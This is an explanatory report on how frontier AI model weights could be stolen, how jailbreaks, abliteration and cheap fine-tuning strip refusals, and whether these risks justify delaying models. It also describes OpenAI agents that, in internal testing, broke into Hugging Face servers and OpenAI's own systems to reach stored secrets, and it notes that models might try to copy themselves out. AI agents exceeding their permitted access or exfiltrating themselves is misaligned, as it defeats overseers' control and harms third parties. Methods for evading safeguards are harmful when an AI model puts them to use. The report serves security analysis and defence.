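# Stolen model weights, jailbreaks and catastrophic misuse: the case for delaying frontier AI, and its critics

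## What are leaked weights and jailbreaks, and how do they connect to catastrophe?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their frontier models while trying to keep them from helping anyone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. To prevent such misuse, the companies keep the models on their own computers and use safeguards to block harmful requests. Theft or a leak takes a model out of the company's control, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

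Some researchers, executives and officials treat the weakness of these barriers as a reason to hold back new models or train them more slowly. Critics reply that the models add little to what a determined attacker can already do, or that if one developer pauses, another will take the lead. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, which include whether a barrier can fail, whether its failure would cause a catastrophe, and whether delay would help. These questions need separate answers, because a barrier can fail without causing harm and delay may not reduce a real danger.

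### Weights, and how a company serves a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text, until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. In a report on protecting weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the file size of frontier models in the terabytes and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at under half a cent for about 750 words by RAND's estimate.

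That gap makes the file worth stealing. A thief skips the expensive part and, according to RAND, needs only the hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

Ordinary customers never receive the model's weights. When someone types a question into a chat window, or a program sends one through an API (an interface for software), the text goes to a data centre where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University security professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control every dealing you have with it. The models you can take home are open-weight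 models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

### What the safeguards do to a request

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can put checks before, inside and after the model. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

Access controls limit who can send requests. A company can bar whole regions or reserve a model for customers it has vetted. Classifiers are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is also trained to refuse dangerous tasks, and this refusal training is the only layer that sits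 in the weights. Monitoring later searches past conversations for patterns that a single message would not show, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. As a last resort, a company can act against a user's account. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's similar layers for biology, which include suspending users and, in extreme cases, contacting law enforcement.

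Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin, so they will sometimes block a programmer who is fixing an innocent bug. Anthropic also bans some accounts by mistake. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which about 42,000 succeeded. Those bans cover all kinds of policy violations, so the total doesn't show how many people wanted help with something dangerous.

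### How a jailbreak differs from a leak

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. In Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak unlocks only answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unlock a whole class of blocked requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because a serious attack usually takes many steps, and someone with only narrow jailbreaks may need a new one for each step.

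Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that probably no company can currently make its models perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company aims to make them hard to find and to catch their use quickly.

A company can hope to block a jailbreak because the jailbroken model is still on its servers. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's withdrawal for nearly three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Once a company installs such a fix, it applies to everyone who uses the service, including attackers.

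Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the company's access controls, classifiers or monitoring, and the company can't cut off their access or patch their copy. Refusal training stays in the weights, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to behave differently at minimal cost. They write that published weights come with "no undo button". Stolen weights can't be recalled either once copies spread.

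A case from Mali illustrates what running a model locally means, though it involved no leak. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a user, probably a consultant to the country's state intelligence service, used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but did not affect the platform itself, because it ran on local models.

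A company that detects a jailbreak can stop further answers, but it cannot take back the ones it has already sent. Closing an account may not stop the person behind it either. One Iranian actor in the same Anthropic report used free accounts spread over 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of this actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the actor split the work into small, innocent-looking requests.

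Leaks also differ in who gets access to the weights. An intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, but anyone can download weights posted on a public site. Theft by intelligence services is a current concern. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale, which leaves them exposed to spying by technically advanced states.

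### The chain from a failed barrier to a catastrophe

Catastrophic misuse means that people deliberately use a model to cause mass casualties, or damage on a comparable scale. For a leak or a jailbreak to end there, five things have to hold together:

1. A model exists that is capable enough to help with such an attack.
2. A malicious actor gets unguarded use of it.
3. The model gives that actor real uplift, meaning that the actor does better with it than with the other tools available.
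4. The actor completes the remaining steps, such as getting materials, testing and delivery.
5. Society's defences fail to prevent or contain the result.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its five links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If each link had a 50% chance, the whole chain would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). Those odds are only an illustration, and nobody has good values for the real ones. Because all five links must happen, a successful jailbreak proves much less than headlines suggest. But even a small chance per attempt can add up to a substantial risk if many people try over many years.

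The odds depend heavily on the actor. A state able to steal a frontier model's weights probably has its own weapons scientists and may gain little from the model. An amateur might gain far more, but would almost certainly be unable to steal the weights from a well-defended data centre, and so depends on a jailbreak or a copy that someone else has put online. There may be no attacker who has both the state's skill at theft and the amateur's need for help, so an argument that relies on both may only work if the stolen copy passes from a state to an amateur.

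Developers already act as though a sufficiently capable model may exist. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, and called the step precautionary. In 2024 Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, told VentureBeat that he was mainly concerned about future models. He said that within two years, a period that has now passed, such models could plausibly matter for national security, for instance through biological weapons.

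Uplift is the link people most often take for granted, and it changes as other tools improve. Suppose that in December 2021 a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, and that no other tool could find it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would rate that jailbreak as severe. The same output would rate zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. This is the idea of marginal risk, that breaking into a guarded model adds no danger if an unguarded one already does the same job. It supports the critics when the model is ordinary, but less so at the frontier, where a new model is most likely to do something that nothing else can.

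Anthropic's misuse report describes a case involving conventional weapons, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why. A sceptic can fairly cite the failure as evidence that hard steps remain after a model has helped. But a model that helps people learn from failed tests is helping with those steps too. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

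Most defences are outside the AI companies' control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates technical safeguards on models from societal ones, and OpenAI lists diagnostics, preparedness and response among the aims of its biodefence plan. Societal defences matter whichever barrier fails, because they do not depend on the attacker using the company's service.

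As of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warned against taking that as proof of safety. The warning is reasonable, because the record is short and covers weaker models than today's. The record also doesn't support treating catastrophe as the normal result of a leak.

### Four things that "delay" can mean

A developer can delay a more capable model at any of four stages: training, use inside the company, limited release to a few chosen outsiders, or general release to the public. People who argue over "delay" often mean different stages.

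Delaying a model's general release mainly reduces the number of people who can try to jailbreak it. A limited release can be very different from a general one, as when Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two versions in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards. Postponing the limited release as well would deny those partners access, and defenders would lose a head start.

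Neither measure removes the weights, which stay on the company's servers whether or not anyone outside can use the model. Keeping a model out of internal use helps somewhat against theft of the weights, because fewer staff and systems need access to them. It also guards against harm that involves no malicious user. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

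Only delaying training ensures that there are no weights to steal yet. It also has the largest downside, because it postpones every benefit of the model, including its use in defence. Evidence that jailbreaks work therefore supports, at most, a later or narrower release. Justifying slower training requires a further argument, about theft or about what happens once the model exists.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and the first safety frameworks

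The best-known early attempt to delay a model's release involved GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced it in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and automated spam, so it published only a much smaller version. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing a family of models from small to large so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released a 345-million-parameter version to the public and gave the larger ones to selected partners.

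OpenAI admitted from the start that others could reproduce its work, and by August it knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of its six-month report. In November OpenAI published the full weights and said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had done research in the meantime. A Cornell survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

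Both sides can cite the GPT-2 delay. It allowed nine months of study, and no one saw the feared misuse, though nobody can tell whether it would have happened without the delay. GPT-2 was too weak to test any claim about catastrophe. The episode does show that withholding weights gains only limited time when other groups can afford to train an equivalent model.

Four years later Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a group of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 it had offered them to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread at once, as reported in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary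 model. Limited release had this weakness because Meta gave out the weights themselves, so any recipient could leak them. Companies that offered their models only through an interface did not run that particular risk.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, argued by contrast that earlier open models had so far done significantly more good than harm and that wider access would benefit everyone. Meta deliberately published the weights of later Llama models.

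The first safety frameworks appeared in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both base the protections a model must have on its dangerous capabilities.

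## How could a frontier model's weights be stolen, and how well are they protected?

A demand for strong security means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. Much of the later work ranks attackers on a scale taken from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. To learn how someone might steal a model's weights, and which attackers could do it, Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

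### Nine kinds of attack, five kinds of attacker

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Fifteen of the methods, in four categories, are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, take over an employee's login, break the system that controls access, or bypass that system, for instance by finding a less guarded copy of the weights. Five methods are specific to AI, such as imitating a model by training on its answers. Three involve eavesdropping or reaching networks that have no outside connection, and three go through suppliers. Seven are physical, ranging from a planted device to a military takeover of the building. The remaining five rely on people, through bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired.

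Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though generally against other digital systems and not to steal AI weights. Each category is a separate route to the weights, so defending one well doesn't make up for leaving another exposed. For example, an attacker can bribe an engineer to steal the weights even if the company's software is flawless.

Nevo and his co-authors sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts then rated how feasible each method would be for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, and they counted any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success. The ratings therefore describe what attackers can do, not how likely anyone is to steal OpenAI's weights.

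Eight methods were rated as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do, which is unsurprising, since states rarely reveal their methods.

### What each security level should withstand

RAND's five security levels match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

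| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
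| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

A system meets one of the first four security levels if it can "likely thwart" the attackers specified for that level, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that it can. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

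The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure them without cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The upper levels therefore rest on informed professional judgement, and nobody has shown by experiment that a company with the SL4 measures would stop an intelligence service.

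### Why the size of the weights helps defenders

A spy can memorise a password or photograph a document, but weights are bulky. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time to copy it out is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits per second, copying takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
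- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Limiting outgoing data to the lower speed gives a company's security staff three months to notice a theft instead of a day. The limit is also attractive because it works whichever of the 38 routes the attacker took. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

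A company selling access to a model has to send replies to its customers, and may move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of its data centres. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose having a separate, trusted server recompute the replies and flag those the model would have been unlikely to produce. In their example of a one-terabyte model, this check raises the time needed to steal the weights undetected from about one day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards.

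A later study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), improves the alarm so that a company can check it after every reply and still keep false alarms rare. It also states that checking replies can narrow this channel but can't close it, because any server that answers questions has to send data out. The remaining leak might be too slow to steal a whole model but fast enough to steal a small secret.

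Rinberg and colleagues point out that if stealing the weights takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having. This applies to a competitor, who wants the latest model, but less to someone planning an attack, who only needs one that is capable enough.

Compression also weakens the protection that comes from the weights' size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could cut the copying time from months to days by compressing the weights first. Their main experiments used small open models, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to a frontier model, but the 93 days in the example may be a large overestimate. The defence they favour is a hidden watermark in the weights, which would help a company prove where a stolen copy came from, but only after the theft.

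The experts in RAND's study argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate use. Anthropic reports having such limits. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy a model unnoticed, which implies that they weren't yet tight enough in May 2025.

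### What the highest level would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, has begun to turn RAND's outline of SL5 into a specification that a company could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can work on the operation for years and spend up to $1 billion.

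The draft puts model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept there in even more isolated zones called weight enclaves, where only approved and signed software can run. A physical device limits how much data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if every other measure fails. People must carry anything larger out on encrypted storage media, and nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

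Much of this takes years to prepare, because companies have to build special facilities and persuade chip makers to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues note, for example, that commercial AI chip suppliers don't currently design their chips to resist physical tampering. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

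Even in theory, it is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material hidden in training data. It is also unclear whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a state. If those links can't be secured, training one model across several distant data centres may become impractical.

The protection described in the draft also conflicts with selling a product, because a network without outside connections can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their main case is a company that uses its best model internally, to automate AI research, and earns less of the model's value from customers. A developer that wanted to protect a model this way would have to give up selling direct access to it, at least until someone designs a safe way to do both. RAND had already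 called for research on that problem.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposes building the protection into hardware. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach that level. He also says that AI models will strengthen attackers who have few resources. If so, the lower security levels may protect less than they did when RAND defined them.

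### How well developers protect their weights now

Anthropic published its security measures in some detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company says it added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security or related roles.

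Anthropic also says these measures are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, or insiders who already have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats without excluding those insiders, so Anthropic's target looks slightly lower than SL3. The company reasoned that a model at this stage would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm, a claim that needs fresh testing with every stronger model.

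Some critics doubt that the company meets even this standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage must cover attacks by espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are unusually well resourced and run cloud data centres. Anthropic says that partners who host its models must apply equivalent security controls, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those controls would hold against the partner itself.

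Outside estimates are rough but similar. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). This was her own estimate, since companies don't state their level publicly. The Financial Times reported 2026 assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. These suggest that the leading companies had not moved far in a year when models became much more capable.

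None of these figures is a measurement. Companies have good reason to hide the details of their defences, and a published list of controls doesn't reveal how many exceptions staff have made to them. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. Outside auditors have examined parts of its security programme, and it holds several standard security certificates, but certificates only show that a company follows recognised practice, which may not be enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Leading developers don't claim to be safe from a determined state, and there is too little evidence to rank them reliably.

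### What intruders have taken so far

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems appears to have been publicly confirmed. The known incidents involve either weights that a developer had already shared or something other than weights.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was LLaMA, in 2023. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

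In the best-known criminal case, an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, according to Thiergart. A US jury later convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets. The documents could help a competitor build AI hardware, but they can't be used to run a chatbot, so the case is better evidence about the risk from insiders than about the theft of weights. Many people regard Google as a leader in security, yet the engineer needed no exotic methods.

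In April 2026, people without authorisation gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through a contractor's environment. They could use the model but did not get its weights, so closing the route in would end their access. The incident shows why RAND treats suppliers as a separate category, since a developer's own defences don't help much if a contractor's are weaker.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with no human thief involved, running code on 41 of the company's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets, usually passwords and access keys, are the kind of thing an attacker collects to reach weights. Thiergart and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that a model may act as an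 insider threat and even try to copy itself out, though their draft doesn't yet include defences designed specifically for that.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders typically stay hidden for years, and frontier models with serious national security value haven't existed for very long. A state would probably keep quiet about a theft, as might the company that lost the weights, whereas a public leak would be hard to miss. The public record is therefore better evidence of whether weights have reached criminals and amateurs than of whether a state already has them.

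### Stealing the method instead of the model

The Google documents suggest a gap in any defence that relies on the weights being too large to steal easily. RAND addressed this problem in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examined how companies could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

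An algorithmic insight can be a few lines of code. It may be in a document, on a laptop or in a researcher's head, and it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent. The report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The people consulted for it rated methods that exploit staff and poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some leaks require no skill from an attacker, as when an employee says too much at a conference.

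Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels that add to the 2024 levels. A company still has to protect its weights, partly because they can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. The main new principle is to divide knowledge up so that few people and few computers hold a complete insight. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal secrecy classifications and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Such measures would seriously hamper a field where people learn by discussing each other's work.

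A stolen insight poses a less direct risk of catastrophic misuse than stolen weights do, because the thief still needs the data and computing power to train a model. That rules out nearly everyone except states and large companies. But the insight can shorten the time before another organisation has an equally capable model, and that organisation may guard its weights badly or publish them.

### Copying a model through its answers

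Someone can also copy part of what a model does without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer never obtains the original weights, and the new model's weights are different. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

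RAND listed distillation among the attacks specific to AI, and its experts agreed in 2024 that they were very unsure how well such methods would work. Brown and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that distilled copies have usually fallen well short of the original. The copier also needs considerable computing power and skill, since the original model's answers only supplement the copier's own training.

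The argument became political in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. US officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios called this "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The article adds that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineers, and it describes the model as still behind the American frontier. So even if the accusation is correct, Moonshot doesn't necessarily have the equivalent of a stolen Claude.

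Distillation may be getting cheaper. In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long exchange so that a model can continue it. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers could use the flaw to move reasoning traces from one model to another. A reasoning trace is the working that a model produces before it answers, and it can teach an imitator more than the answer alone. Xint claims that this could have made copying cheaper.

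Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation, because the copier takes only what any customer could receive. Developers instead have to look for suspicious accounts and unusual volumes of questions, or limit how much each account can ask. Safeguards against misuse should help a little, since nobody can train on answers that the model refuses to give. But harmless answers still convey a model's general skill at programming or biology, and the copier alone decides what safeguards, if any, the copy will have.

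## What can someone do with the weights that the company's own service prevents?

Someone with a stolen copy of a model can use it without the checks the company runs outside the model, so they can ask it anything and train it further for work the company forbids. Only protections inside the weights could still hinder them, and researchers have measured how well those protections work.

Researchers have no confirmed theft to study, but developers regularly publish the weights of capable models, and researchers can do anything to those models that a thief could do to a stolen one. These open-weight models are a good guide to whether safeguards would survive a leak, but a poorer guide to how much harm a leak could do, because the best closed models are more capable.

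### Why refusals come off so easily

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show that a company cannot withdraw a model once others have its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

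The refusal training in the weights seems to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin still holds whatever it learned about it.

Someone with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals in two main ways. They can fine-tune it further on examples of a model complying, or they can use abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals and needs no training examples.

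Early experiments removed models' safety behaviour for little money. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorists' use of AI, one team needed only ten examples and a few dollars to do this to a commercial model through its developer's own paid fine-tuning service. Another team used a single graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%.

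The problem persists in newer models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack.

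That result counts only attacks that lower a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this condition, some models appeared even more harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful, so a compliance rate on its own can overstate the danger.

*Guardrails Under Test* also reports on a trial in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two models whose safety training had been removed before the trial complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, the full refusal rate was 57%.

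Most people who want a model stripped of its refusals can download one that someone else has made. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", though many are presumably versions of the same few originals. Some users have good reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because safeguards on Claude models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it.

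There is less evidence about very large models. *Guardrails Under Test* says that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, but that removing them gets harder as models grow and can damage the model. According to the paper, there was no known public result for Kimi K2's much larger successor, Kimi K3. A thief who stole a frontier model might therefore have to accept some loss of quality, and nobody has published a measurement of that loss.

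### What government testers found in the strongest open models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

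CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so these results show only what a user could get by asking. CAISI calls them a lower bound.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

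The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which is close to what a thief would have. The difference between the two averages therefore roughly measures how much an attacker could gain, in this one kind of task, by stealing a leading closed model instead of downloading an open one. The gap was wider on a harder test of building exploits, where the strongest models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 did so in none.

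### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do, but a capable attacker might also train it to do more. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

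The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability to answer general science questions. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser and data prepared by experts, and another on hacking exercises.

The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained one beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

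Hacking ability barely changed, because the original model had never refused in the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. On the simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints.

Someone with the weights can also keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network probably could not do so unnoticed.

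OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study was more demanding than the usual check of whether a model refuses as released. Even so, OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated what the model could do, including small training sets and simple tools. The result was also reassuring only because of the limits of gpt-oss's ability, since its safeguards had failed almost completely. It doesn't carry over to stronger models, and by June 2026 anyone could download one that matched an OpenAI model newer than o3.

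Wallace and colleagues had warned that if developers compare each release only with the open models already available, risk could build to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to increase it much.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach is to simulate attacks during training so that the finished model resists them. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics while leaving its other processing intact.

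These defences have mostly failed under independent testing. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models, including five specially hardened versions of a Llama model, each of which failed against at least one attack. Developers often claim that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them.

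A defence can also fail without hostile training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might remove the safeguard by accident.

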